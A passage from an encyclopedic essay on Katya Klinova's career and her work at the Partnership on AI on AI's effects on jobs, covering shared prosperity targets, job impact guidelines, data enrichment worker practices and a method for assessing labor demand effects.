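# Katya Klinova: her career at Google, the Partnership on AI and the United Nations

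## Education, Google and the move into AI policy

Katya Klinova works on how artificial intelligence affects jobs, especially the supply of good jobs for people without advanced degrees and people in poorer countries. She trained in computer science, worked at Google, earned a Harvard degree in international development, and then ran the labor and economy program of the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings technology companies, civil society groups and academics together to write guidance on AI. She later moved to UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's Innovation Lab. Her central claim is that the companies building AI should be accountable for its effect on the supply of good jobs, instead of leaving workers and taxpayers to bear the consequences.

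Some people inside those companies know her work. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024), a paper from Google, thanks her (misspelled "Kilnova") in a list of "economists outside Google" that also includes Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, three of the best-known researchers on technology and work. An acknowledgement is thin evidence of influence.

### The Partnership on AI

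The founding companies announced the Partnership on AI (PAI) on 28 September 2016. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, named them as DeepMind, Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. PAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* page adds Apple and gives 2017 as the year six nonprofit directors joined the board. The bylaws require as many nonprofit directors as company directors. Around Klinova's time there, PAI counted more than 100 partners in 13 countries, including Amazon, Apple, the American Civil Liberties Union and the BBC. Over half were nonprofits.

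Much of the Partnership on AI's money comes from companies. Under its *Transparency and Governance* statement, directors do not decide what individual projects conclude, and the companies' main funding goes to general operations, so a company cannot tie it to a project it likes.

PAI can require very little of its members. An applicant needs the board's approval, and a company then makes a yearly contribution. *Steering AI for shared prosperity*, a May 2023 brief by Klinova and her PAI colleague Stephanie Bell, conceded that groups of this kind have no power to regulate or enforce, but argued that they compensate by experimenting more freely than intergovernmental bodies can. Access Now, a digital rights organization, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member because it had not seen PAI change the attitude of member companies. It also wanted outright bans on technologies such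 as facial recognition, which a group with this membership was unlikely to endorse, so its disappointment was partly predictable. Its complaint about the companies is harder to dismiss, because Klinova's proposals at PAI depended heavily on companies choosing to adopt them.

### Labor demand and the trouble with "augmenting"

Labor demand is how much work of a given kind employers want to buy at a given wage. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), which Klinova wrote with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, points out that a fall in labor demand can lower pay, reduce the number of jobs, or both. Technology can therefore hurt workers even when unemployment is low. In an interview at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Klinova acknowledged that nobody had yet seen unemployment they could confidently blame on technology (*The Future of Artificial Intelligence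 and Its Impact on the Economy*, 2021). She pointed instead to wages, which had stagnated or fallen for Americans without college degrees over about four decades while the economy grew.

A labor-saving technology lowers total labor demand in the economy, while a labor-complementing technology, which Klinova also calls labor-using, raises it. Both definitions depend on a technology's effects, so nobody can be certain which one fits a product before it reaches the market.

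Labor-augmenting technology raises each worker's output, but it can also be labor-saving. The term sounds good for workers, and some AI companies use it in their sales material. Klinova and Korinek imagine a firm whose new AI tool lets each worker produce 10 percent more per hour. To make the same quantity as before, the firm needs about 9 percent fewer workers (they round this to 10). The effect on those workers depends on whether the firm cuts its price, and on how many more units customers buy if it does.

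Economists call the customers' response the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose that labor is the firm's only cost and that it passes on the whole saving, so the price falls to 1/1.1 of what it was. With a constant elasticity *e*, sales grow by a factor of 1.1^*e*. Each worker now makes 1.1 times as much, so the workforce changes by a factor of 1.1^(*e* − 1). With the same tool, the firm ends up with 10 percent more workers if the elasticity is 2, about 5 percent fewer if it is 0.5, and the same number if it is 1.

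This covers only one firm. The total also depends on suppliers, competitors and what else customers do with the money they save, so Klinova and Korinek proposed a method for tracing those effects.

Klinova's second complaint about the word "augmenting" is that anyone can use it. At a seminar of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, she noted that a company can claim the label even if its software tracks workers' movements and denies them an extra break. The transcript is GovAI's *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*.

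### Computer science and Google

According to her Partnership on AI staff biography, the fullest account of her education, Klinova earned a B.Sc. cum laude in applied mathematics and computer science at Rostov State University in Russia. She then earned an M.Sc. in networks and data science, awarded jointly by the University of Reading, the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki and Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. She held an Erasmus Mundus scholarship, a European Union award for such joint degrees. Some shorter biographies credit this same M.Sc. to Reading alone, and others to Madrid alone. None of the biographies gives a year for either degree.

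At Google she held managerial posts in Chrome, Play (the app store), Developer Relations (which deals with outside programmers) and Search. PAI's biography credits her with launching Google's early AI-enabled services and driving their adoption worldwide. According to OECD's *Katya Klinova*, a 2023 conference biography, she led the design and execution of "product growth strategies" for those services, which means getting more people to use them rather than building the AI inside them.

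It is hard to judge how much Klinova achieved at Google, because the only sources for her work there are biographies on the sites of her employers and hosts, which give no service names, user numbers or dates. Klinova has said that she spent about a decade in Silicon Valley, and Aspen Digital's *Katya Klinova* mentions "a long career at Google", but neither account makes clear how much of that decade she spent at Google.

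### Harvard, the United Nations and the word "economist"

After that decade she returned to university for a Master in Public Administration in International Development at Harvard. The Harvard Kennedy School's *Master in Public Administration in International Development (M.P.A./I.D.)* page describes a two-year program centered on economics, with heavy quantitative training and an emphasis on policy practice. An older notice, the Economic Research Forum's *Master in Public Administration in International Development*, describes the core courses in microeconomics, macroeconomics and quantitative methods as doctoral level. Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist who studies trade and development, co-founded the program. According to Olia, its director, many successful applicants did not study economics as undergraduates, and engineers are among those who enroll, so Klinova, a computer scientist from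 Google, was not an odd fit.

The Google paper describes Klinova as an economist. This is accurate in the sense used by ministries and development banks, where the word covers someone with graduate training in economics who applies it to policy. It fits poorly in the academic sense, since her biographies list no doctorate in economics and no post in an economics department. Those biographies don't call her an economist either, and in interviews she tends to speak of economists as other people, whose findings she passes on. She is best described as a policy specialist who knows economics well and who wrote her most technical paper with an academic economist.

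Her first job at the United Nations was in the Executive Office of the Secretary-General, where she helped prepare the launch of the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018). The strategy is dated September 2018, so she started there before that month. It is unclear from the biographies whether she held the post before, during or after her Harvard studies.

The internal strategy set out how the UN system would support the use of AI, biotechnology, blockchain and robotics to advance the 2030 Sustainable Development Agenda, the goals that member states adopted in 2015. Its four commitments included building the UN's own knowledge of these technologies and helping governments build theirs. As with her work at Google, Klinova's part in the strategy is known only from her biographies, which describe it simply as "preparing" the strategy.

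### What AI might do to poorer countries

At Harvard, Klinova researched how AI would affect economic growth in low- and middle-income countries. Bruegel's *Katya Klinova* calls this work "policy research". No public copy of the paper seems to exist under either Katya or Ekaterina, the name on one listing of her handbook chapter *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, so its method and findings are unknown. Her later writing and remarks on the subject, which draw on three economists in particular, are a fair guide to her position after Harvard, though not necessarily to the paper.

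Klinova's concern about trade comes from Rodrik. Many poor countries grew by offering the world a large workforce at low wages. She told Brookings that if production came to need less labor, that advantage would shrink, and lower-income countries would find it harder to keep catching up this way.

Lant Pritchett, a development economist, argues that companies automate so much because rich countries tightly restrict immigration, which makes workers scarcer there and increases the reward for inventing machines to replace them. He would prefer to let more workers move to where the shortages are. In the OECD's *We can shape policies to steer AI towards inclusive growth. Here’s how* (October 2021), Klinova described how this automation can spread to other countries. A multinational with a shrinking workforce at home pays a large fixed cost to develop an automated system, but another copy costs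 little, so the company may install it everywhere, including in countries that badly need formal jobs.

Taxes also favor replacing workers with machines. Klinova cites an estimate by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo that the United States taxes labor at an effective rate of 25 percent, and software and equipment at 5 percent. A machine that costs slightly more than a worker before tax can therefore be cheaper after tax. In her 2023 summary of the handbook chapter, Klinova borrows Pritchett's description of the result, in which some of the world's scarcest talent, that of AI researchers, goes into making decent jobs harder to find.

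Acemoglu contributed the idea of an "inappropriate technology", one that suits conditions in the country that developed it but makes poor use of another country's resources. Low- and middle-income countries tend to have many workers and little capital, so a technology designed solely to save labor helps them much less than it helps an aging rich country, even if it works perfectly.

Klinova's favorite example is the self-order kiosk in fast food restaurants. She told the GovAI seminar that once companies had invested in kiosks for California and the rest of the United States, the kiosks were so cheap to deploy elsewhere that workers could not compete, however low their wages. She showed a photograph of kiosks in South Africa, where unemployment was 29 percent even before the pandemic. "It was not the time to be eliminating formal sector jobs," she said.

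The example shows the mechanism well, and it also shows that the danger goes beyond export factories, since a restaurant has to serve its customers where they are. As evidence it is weak. She gave no count of the jobs that disappeared, and the 29 percent is background, not an effect of the kiosks. "However low" is also too strong, because a kiosk still needs hardware, installation and repairs, and at some wage the cashier is cheaper. (That wage may of course be one that nobody can live on.)

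AI tools can also help poor countries, because a tool that makes a nurse or a farmer more productive costs little to reproduce. Klinova and Korinek say that AI could open up work to people who never had access to much training. So AI may help or hurt poorer countries, depending on which products companies in rich countries choose to develop. The people who lose jobs in South Africa have no say in those choices and no claim on the taxes that the companies pay at home. Even a government that compensated its own displaced workers generously would leave out those in South Africa.

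### From Silicon Valley to PAI

Klinova explained her change of career in October 2021 on the podcast How AI Happens, in the episode *Responsible AI Economics with Katya Klinova & The Partnership on AI*. She had left university convinced that access to computing and information would be a great equalizer, so she went to Silicon Valley. A decade later, computing had become far cheaper, but inequality was, if anything, a bigger concern. Living in San Francisco, she saw a very rich technology elite alongside people whom the boom had left behind "in the most cruel ways". She thought consumers had gained from free services and cheap smartphones, but that people also need to gain as producers, through stable and decently paid work, where the record looked much worse. She returned to university to find out what had been wrong with her "20-year-old theory of change".

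That study "naturally led" her to PAI, she said. She emphasized that human rights groups, labor organizations and academics made up more than 60 percent of its members, by her count, and that it aimed to turn companies' published AI principles into daily practice.

It is also uncertain when she joined PAI. She told Brookings that PAI's first report, on criminal justice, came out before her time. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Katya Klinova* page lists a webinar on technology and the future of work that she moderated on 29 September 2020. She founded PAI's AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative, which also began in 2020, so she joined no later than that year.

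## Leading the labor and economy program at the Partnership on AI

Klinova's main project at PAI was the AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative. PAI announced it in June 2020 with a call for nominations to a steering committee and convened the committee that September, according to the timeline on its *Step 1* page.

The Initiative began from a complaint that people debating the future of work argued at length about how workers, schools and governments should adapt to AI, but said much less about what the companies building it should do. Partnership on AI's *AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative* page explains why the Initiative focused on companies. They build most of the AI that people use, and they often operate worldwide, while a government usually looks after one country. Many researchers were also already working on government policy. PAI added that a democratic process should decide the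 world's economic future, and that it did not want to replace or impede regulation. It also listed benefits for companies that took part, such as attracting engineers who care about ethics and getting a head start on future disclosure rules.

### The committee and Klinova's collaborators

The Partnership on AI's *Welcoming The AI Shared Prosperity Initiative Steering Committee* introduced the committee's 23 members. Daron Acemoglu was one of the academic economists. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, was also a member, as were staff from Microsoft, DeepMind, IBM and Intel. Members from labor organizations included Damon Silvers, policy director of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and Reema Nanavati of the Self Employed Women's Association, which organizes women in informal work in India.

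Klinova and Bell later wrote that they spent the first few months getting this group to agree on a vocabulary and a set of problems before asking it for solutions. The members agreed more easily than the two had expected, partly, they thought, because everyone was committed to the Initiative's goals. That commitment also makes the agreement less significant, since people who join a committee on shared prosperity already partly support its aims. In addition, the members from the big AI companies were mostly policy staff, researchers and designers, who seldom decide which products get funded.

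Anton Korinek was the Initiative's senior academic advisor and a committee member, and he helped with the drafting. Stephanie Bell, who had studied politics and development at Oxford, edited the Initiative's first report and ran its research with workers. Avital Balwit, a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote several chapters of that report. Sonam Jindal, another PAI colleague, focused on the people who label data for AI systems. The Ford Foundation helped pay for the Initiative.

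### Shared prosperity targets

The committee's nine sessions between September 2020 and April 2021 led to *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, usually called the Agenda, which the Partnership on AI (PAI) released on 17 May 2021. Its central proposal was that AI companies adopt shared prosperity targets, which are measurable commitments to expand the number of good jobs in the wider economy. PAI's *PAI Launches New Phase of Cooperative Initiative to Share Prosperity of AI* (2021) sums up the aim as making AI "good jobs positive".

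A company with such a target would track how many jobs its AI creates or destroys, what those jobs pay, how good they are, and who gets them. For job quality, the Agenda drew on indicators from the International Labour Organization and the OECD. Those indicators describe whole countries, so someone would first have to adapt them to a single company.

One candidate measure for pay was labor's share, which is a company's wages divided by the value it adds. For example, a hypothetical firm adds $10 million of value a year and pays $6 million in wages, a share of 60 percent. After it brings in an AI system, it adds $12 million and pays $6.6 million. Its workers as a group earn 10 percent more, but their share falls to 55 percent because everyone else's income from the firm grew faster. If the same thing happened across the economy, the system would count as labor-complementing even though it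 widened the gap between workers and owners.

A company could also make its figures look better by handing its worst-paid work to a contractor or by including its executives' salaries. The paper therefore proposed counting suppliers and reporting each category of worker separately. It also proposed counting customers, since a company that sells AI may affect far more jobs at the firms that buy it than on its own payroll.

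The carbon target was the model for all this. The Agenda traced the comparison to a talk that Acemoglu gave in October 2019. At the GovAI seminar, Klinova explained that the climate is too complex for anyone to predict how one investment will affect it, but a company can count its emissions and use them as a proxy. She wanted a similar proxy for jobs.

The comparison between jobs and carbon emissions is weakest on measurement, where Klinova needed it to hold. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and a factory can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns. Jobs are not interchangeable in this way, and a software company has no comparable way to measure the jobs lost at its customers' competitors. The paper acknowledged part of this difficulty by asking whether some effects on jobs are too indirect for a company to answer for, and it likened them to "Scope 3"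 emissions, those from a company's suppliers and customers.

They hoped that companies making or using AI would adopt the targets voluntarily or under pressure from regulators. They suggested that an outside body might certify the results, as Fairtrade does for coffee, or that governments might require companies to report them. The Agenda is largely a list of questions that someone would have to answer before a target could exist, and it presents itself that way.

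### Robert Seamans's questions

Klinova and Bell presented the Agenda at the GovAI seminar, with Korinek as chair. The discussant was Robert Seamans, an economist at New York University who had worked on technology policy for President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. He liked the project, but pointed out that measuring something is much harder than calling it measurable, and asked how likely firms were to regulate themselves.

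Seamans and his colleagues had surveyed AI start-ups, and about 60 percent reported having ethical AI principles, more than he had expected. Start-ups that worked closely with a large technology firm were more likely to have them, so he suggested that PAI recruit the large firms first and let the small ones follow. He took the survey as a sign that firms would adopt a framework like PAI's.

It supports a weaker conclusion. A company can easily publish principles and is hard to catch breaking them, but a missed target is visible. The Agenda had noted that many influential organizations had principles about sharing AI's benefits, but it reported no known case of one turning them into verifiable targets.

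Klinova agreed with Seamans about measurement, and later in the seminar called it her most immediate challenge and the question "that keeps me up at night". She thought the measure had to be honest, substantial and as easy to understand as a "free range" label on a box of eggs. Corporate carbon targets had taken two decades to build momentum, and she did not think there would be that much time with AI.

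She also said that "we're not anti-automation". She argued that automation had gone well in the past, but that this was a poor guide to the future because economic and social conditions had changed. Seamans had listed some of the changes, including weaker unions, greater inequality and more concentrated industries. In his research, greater exposure to AI went with faster employment growth among high-income occupations and slower growth among low-income ones, which also gave her view some support.

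They differed more over government. Seamans opposed taxing technologies that seem likely to replace workers, because nobody can identify them in advance. He preferred self-regulation to government rules. Klinova saw the danger in such a tax but wanted governments to use their research funding to favor technology that complements workers. Seamans then asked about a rule under which the government would buy only from firms that had adopted PAI's framework. "I would love that," she replied. Officials who wanted to buy worker-friendly software had little information beyond the vendor's marketing, and they could use the framework to decide what to ask for even if no law required it.

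This was probably the most practical idea of the afternoon, because it would have given companies a reason beyond goodwill to adopt the targets. PAI's later suggestions for policymakers cover standards, regulation and tax breaks, but not government purchasing.

Korinek asked what would happen to the plan if machines could one day do every job more cheaply than people. Klinova answered that society might eventually have to separate income and dignity from employment, but that most people would depend on work in the meantime. She warned that if good jobs disappeared too quickly, public anger could stop technological progress altogether. She also said that even the boldest proposals for a basic income came to only $10,000 to $13,000 a year. Her program was therefore a plan for a transition, and she did not say how long she expected it to last.

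### From targets to guidelines

In June 2023, PAI published the Initiative's main practical product, *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*. Klinova, Bell and Jindal developed the text under the committee's guidance. They drew on Bell's research with frontline workers in the United States, India and sub-Saharan Africa, who told her they valued AI tools that helped with the core tasks of their jobs.

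The Guidelines have two parts, a job impact assessment and a set of recommended practices. For the assessment, a company records which of 10 signals of opportunity and 18 signals of risk apply to its AI system. The opportunities include creating new paid tasks and suiting the needs of lower-income countries. The risks include eliminating a job's core tasks, cutting workers' breaks and predicting the lowest wage that someone will accept. The company then works out which groups would gain or lose and repeats the exercise for its suppliers and customers.

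The self-order kiosks in Klinova's South African example remove the core task of a cashier, which is a risk signal. They also save labor in a country with very high unemployment, so the company could not claim that they suit a lower-income economy. Shorter lines and cheaper meals might count as an opportunity, but under the Guidelines the company may not set the customers' gain against the cashiers' loss. New informal work, such as street vending, would not make up for the lost formal jobs either. The company has to draw up a plan for each risk, starting with the most severe, and the plan might involve compensating the people affected. If no plan would work, the Guidelines treat that as a strong argument for changing the product or its rollout.

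An assessor marks a signal as present if its likelihood is above zero, and also when in doubt. By that rule, most workplace software would show several risk signals, so the number of signals is a poor guide to which products do the most harm. The list was meant to prepare people for a discussion and to show where deeper analysis is worthwhile.

The second part recommends 15 practices for organizations that make AI and 17 for those that use it. Both lists begin with a public commitment to identify, disclose and reduce the risk of severe harm to the labor market. Makers of AI should also build systems that complement workers, especially low-paid ones, and ask their customers to follow the Guidelines. Organizations that use AI should stay neutral when workers try to form a union, pay for the extra work AI creates, and share productivity gains with staff. They should also prefer vendors that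 have committed to the Guidelines. This preference is a voluntary version of the purchasing rule Seamans had raised.

In 2021, the Agenda called for targets that an outsider could check. The later Guidelines set no target for the number of jobs and provide no one to verify a company's work, so a company that adopts them is promising to follow a process.

"Good jobs positive" suggests a net figure, like carbon neutrality, in which jobs gained in one place can make up for jobs lost in another. The Agenda warned that a healthy total can hide losses for particular groups. Two years later, Klinova, Bell and Jindal rejected the concept of a "net benefit" altogether as incompatible with human rights. If a company may not offset one group's losses with another's gains, no single number can sum up its record, and the comparison with carbon neutrality no longer holds.

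The most likely reason for the change is the measurement problem, which both Bell and Klinova had called their biggest challenge. With the new format, a union can go through the signals without an economist before it negotiates over new software. But a vendor can still call its product "worker-augmenting" without producing any figures, an abuse the targets were supposed to end.

No AI company appears to have published a completed job impact assessment. Two steering committee members described future work on the Guidelines. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI wrote in an endorsement that the company was pleased to help PAI "refine and operationalize" them, and Lama Nachman of Intel looked forward to helping test them. The endorsement from a third member, the Venmo co-founder Andrew Kortina, was closer to doubt about voluntary guidelines than to praise for them. He predicted that companies would find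 it easiest to profit from AI by cutting staff, and hoped that policymakers were looking at ways to redistribute the profits.

The clearest trace of the Initiative inside an AI company is a citation that predates the Guidelines. In their May 2023 brief for the United Nations, Klinova and Bell reported that a leading AI company had cited the Agenda in its own work on labor markets. Their footnote identifies that work as OpenAI's 2022 research agenda on the economic effects of models that write code. People at OpenAI had evidently read the Agenda, which is unsurprising, since Cullen O'Keefe had helped write it and his colleagues Clark and Mishkin had served on the committee. Klinova and Bell also cited two academic works that mention the Agenda, one of which Korinek co-wrote.

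The brief drew four lessons from the Initiative's first three years. Groups like it should form early, while a technology can still change direction. They need new ways to hear from people in other countries whom the technology affects. A varied membership helps get recommendations used, and groups outside government can test ideas that intergovernmental bodies later take up. The brief gives the least evidence for the lesson about membership. It reports that members championed the cause within their organizations but names no product that changed as a result.

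### The people who prepare AI's data

Klinova also founded PAI's program on data enrichment, the human work of labeling, cleaning and checking the data used to train AI systems. Many data enrichment workers work through online platforms, often without formal protections and on a different continent from the company that needs the data. If a client rejects a large batch of their work, they often lose the pay for it and get lower ratings on the platform.

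PAI held workshops on the problem in 2020 and published a white paper in 2021. It then tried out the recommendations at DeepMind, one of its founding members. Jindal (2022), in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*, described the trial and credited Klinova with championing the work and serving on the team that carried it out. The team reduced the white paper to five guidelines:

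- pay every worker more than the local living wage
- run a small pilot before the main project
- choose workers who suit the task
- give them tested instructions
- set up a regular way for them to reach the researchers

DeepMind tested the new process with two research teams before extending it to the whole company. Its reviewers allow no exceptions to the living wage or to giving workers a way to contact researchers. DeepMind also banned mass rejections without a reason and uses only vendors in regions where workers receive cash instead of vouchers. DeepMind (2022) confirmed that it bases its work on these practices.

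The trial had practical problems with the platforms. Some reveal only a worker's country, so DeepMind's researchers fall back on a national average wage, which may be too low in an expensive city. Some also make it difficult to message workers or rehire them. Several researchers worried about the cost, but DeepMind's leadership concluded that clear rules would save time and produce better data.

This is the best-documented adoption of anything Klinova's program produced, though the documents come from the two partners. The favorable comments that Jindal reported came from DeepMind's researchers. She acknowledged that the effect on workers was hard to assess so soon, and that PAI could not audit companies. DeepMind was also an easy place to start, because it already had an ethics committee for research on human subjects. Few other companies seem to have adopted the guidelines. *AI Ethics*,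 a blog post from 2025 or later, reports that PAI's site named only one company that had done so, Google DeepMind.

The data enrichment work probably got further than the job impact assessment because it required less of companies. DeepMind controlled its own spending on data and stood to gain from better labels. The assessment may require a company to give up or redesign a product that makes money precisely because it replaces workers.

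### Klinova's departure and PAI's later work

Klinova also served as PAI's acting director of research and programs. Her Aspen Digital biography lists the post without dates. It is also unclear exactly when she left PAI. She was still on staff when the Guidelines came out in June 2023, and in an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that links to them, she described PAI as the place "where I work". After leaving, she joined the United Nations.

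Bell stayed at PAI and became its chief programs and insights officer, according to her Skoll Foundation biography. In December 2025, PAI described a two-year project, supported by the Ford Foundation, to give employees a say in how their companies introduce AI. PAI's *AI is reshaping our jobs* presents the project as a continuation of the work behind the Guidelines.

PAI has also started an initiative called Shaping Economic Futures in the AI Era. Its steering committee comes from labor, civil society, industry and universities, much like the one Klinova assembled in 2020. The new committee will help recommend actions for policymakers and others with a stake in AI, whereas Klinova's Initiative chose to focus on what companies could do themselves.

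## The method she and Anton Korinek proposed for judging AI's effect on jobs

A company that adopted a shared prosperity target would need a way to work out how its products affect jobs outside the company. Klinova and Korinek made a first attempt at one in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, a seven-page paper for an AI ethics conference held the same week PAI released its Agenda. They wrote it for developers with no training in economics. Their method consists of seven questions about a product, starting with its effects on the company that installs it and working outward to the whole labor market. Users judge whether the product will lead to more or less work, for whom and where, without estimating numbers, and they can skip a question if the effects it covers look small.

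### Seven questions about a chatbot

Their main example is the customer service chatbot, software that answers customers by text or voice in place of a human agent.

1. Which workers will the system displace, and where? Customer service agents lose work, and the United States, India and the Philippines have large centers of them. Most of these are formal jobs with predictable hours and pay.
2. For which workers will it create new demand, and where? Chatbot companies hire engineers, salespeople and product managers. Most of these jobs require a degree and cluster in a few places. They are probably fewer than the jobs lost, since one chatbot company can serve many clients.
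3. Will customers buy more of the company's product, and will the company then need more workers? A company that spends less on support may cut its prices. It may also offer help where it never did before, such as in a pop-up on its website. Hiring could rise somewhat across the company, though probably not much among support agents.
4. What happens to suppliers? The company needs fewer workstations and less office space. If its sales grow, it also buys more of whatever goes into its product.
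5. What happens to competitors? If the company's lower prices draw customers away from its rivals, they may cut staff.
6. What happens to businesses whose products go with this one, as cream goes with coffee? Klinova and Korinek expected no significant effect from chatbots.
7. How will wages adjust? Displaced agents eventually find other work, which adds to the economy's output, but their competition for jobs pushes down the pay of less-skilled workers. AI engineers earn more, and so do the company's owners.

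Klinova and Korinek concluded that chatbots would probably increase inequality. They did not say whether chatbots raise or lower the total demand for labor, which their questions are meant to determine. Without estimates of the size of each effect, nobody can tell whether the new engineering jobs and extra sales make up for the lost agent jobs.

A driverless vehicle that delivers groceries displaces delivery drivers too, often gig workers whose jobs are insecure and physically hard. But someone still has to take the groceries off the shelves and load them, and these "pickers" need about the same skills as the drivers. Their work may be safer, and there may be more of it, because the vehicle also replaces the unpaid shopping that households now do themselves.

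Total grocery purchases would barely change, which would hardly affect suppliers. Car sales, public transport and small vendors outside the store might lose some business. Klinova and Korinek still expected income to shift from less-skilled workers to engineers, but with smaller losses than from chatbots, because many drivers could become pickers. A count of jobs would not show this difference, which depends on whether the people who lose the old jobs can do the new ones.

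### Why a tool that helps workers can still cost jobs

To illustrate the question about product demand, the table returns to the firm whose "augmenting" tool raises each worker's output by 10 percent. It starts from 100 workers, keeps the same assumptions, and adds a firm that passes on only half its saving. The figures are an illustration, since Klinova and Korinek gave only the turning point, an elasticity of 1.

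| Elasticity of demand | Workers if the firm passes on the whole saving | Workers if it passes on half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 93 |
| 1 | 100 | 95 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 |

A firm that keeps half the saving therefore adds no jobs even when customers respond strongly to price. Competition usually forces firms to cut prices when their costs fall. Klinova later pointed out that the leading AI companies tend to operate in markets with little competition, where customers may not get the full benefit.

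*What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a real tool of this kind, an AI assistant that raised call center agents' productivity by 15 percent overall, with most of the gain going to novices. If the number of calls stayed the same, 87 agents could do the work of 100. Making calls cheaper to answer seldom leads people to call more, though shorter waits might bring in a few more calls.

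### Lost livelihoods as a kind of pollution

The seven questions are useful only if developers think the answers concern them. Klinova and Korinek described two ways of judging whether they do. If an AI system only has to follow accepted ethical rules, its makers could put millions of people out of work without doing anything wrong, leaving workers to retrain and taxpayers to pay for the safety net. If its makers are also responsible for its consequences, mass displacement is itself an ethical failure that they must avoid.

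Klinova and Korinek compared lost livelihoods to pollution. A company that emits carbon does not pay for the damage, so its prices are too low. Economists would tax the emissions, and they added that the company has a duty to cut them even where no tax exists. Similarly, a company that replaces workers does not pay for the distress this causes their families and towns.

The comparison with pollution is inexact because smoke harms neighbors without making anyone else better off. When a company undercuts a rival, the rival's workers lose but customers gain, and economists usually treat this as a transfer from one group to another. Much of the argument therefore depends on caring how gains are distributed, as Klinova and Korinek acknowledged. The argument is stronger for harms such as addiction and family breakdown, which benefit nobody.

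They acknowledged that the method does not give the precise size of effects, and that effects that travel through trade and supply chains are very uncertain. They suggested weighting each answer by how sure the user is of it. They also acknowledged that the method leaves out job quality. Judged by labor demand alone, a technology that replaced 1 million good jobs with 3.5 million equally paid but degrading ones would look like a success.

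### What has happened to customer service jobs

The best test of the chatbot prediction so far comes from American payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP through June 2026 and finds no economy-wide job loss from AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while it grew about 10 percent in less exposed occupations. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

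Customer service fits this pattern. The number of customer service representatives has fallen noticeably in the two youngest age groups and grown in the older ones, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which draws on the same payroll data.

Klinova and Korinek were right that these jobs were vulnerable, but they expected layoffs that would push down wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies had mostly hired fewer young people, and that employment had so far changed much more than base pay. The 2021 paper sorted workers by skill and location and left out age. Much of the harm now falls on people who were never hired, and a company that reviewed only its own layoffs would overlook them.

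The dashboard also supports their doubts about "augmenting". Young people's employment is weaker in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks over to AI, but it is not reliably stronger where more of the use is collaborative.

It is uncertain how much of the decline AI caused. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. The SIEPR review cites two studies in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. With fuller controls, the decline among young workers becomes notable only in 2024, when AI is a more plausible cause.

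The direct effect on customer service also looks modest. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders. Only 21 percent had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 percent. If all the organizations surveyed were the same size, that would be about 3.5 percent of their agents.

Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, reported in October 2026 that worldwide call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). But the Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing in August, according to Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. Both can be true if other countries lost more jobs than the Philippines gained.

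Revelio's data also give some evidence on whether displaced agents can move into the new jobs. Of the call center workers in middle-income countries who moved to other work, only 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. This is close to what Klinova and Korinek feared, although people surely left call centers for low-paid work before chatbots too.

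### Why the field builds what it builds

The seven questions deal with one product at a time. In *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, her chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Klinova asked why so much AI saves labor. She borrowed a scheme from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in which four forces shape any activity: law, markets, social norms and "architecture", meaning the built-in features of a setting that affect people whether or not they are aware of them.

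Her law and markets category included the tax and immigration rules that make replacing workers more profitable. Her example was trucking, where an industry group projected a shortage of 160,000 American drivers by 2028. The United States could admit that many immigrants, or it could develop driverless trucks and displace all 3.6 million of its truck drivers. She granted that driverless trucks might be worth having because they could make roads safer, but she thought the case for replacing nurses was weaker.

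She also discussed what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which replace workers while barely raising productivity. She argued that a self-service kiosk mostly shifts the cashier's work to customers, who do it unpaid. With such a small gain in productivity, prices hardly fall and customers have little extra to spend, so few new jobs appear elsewhere to replace those lost.

The chapter's most original part is about norms. Klinova looked at how 10 leading AI labs described themselves in 2021, and among the companies only Microsoft stated a clear aim of complementing people. Meanwhile, researchers were competing on the field's standard tests to beat people at reading, listening and seeing, which most people use every day to earn a living. SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, listed a human score of 89.8, and the best system had just reached 90.4.

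Klinova traced some of this ambition to *Star Trek*, whose characters live in plenty without having to work. The series barely explains how their society came to share its wealth. She also cited a survey of 600 technology founders and executives, in which 62.1 percent favored redistributing income but not regulating business.

Her evidence on norms is weaker than her evidence on taxes. A lab's description of itself is partly publicity, and a system that reads as well as a person can complement workers as well as replace them. Klinova conceded the second point, but doubted that such systems would complement workers unless the field changed its goals. She also wrote that much remained to be understood about how norms affect the direction of AI.

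### Steering without a forecast

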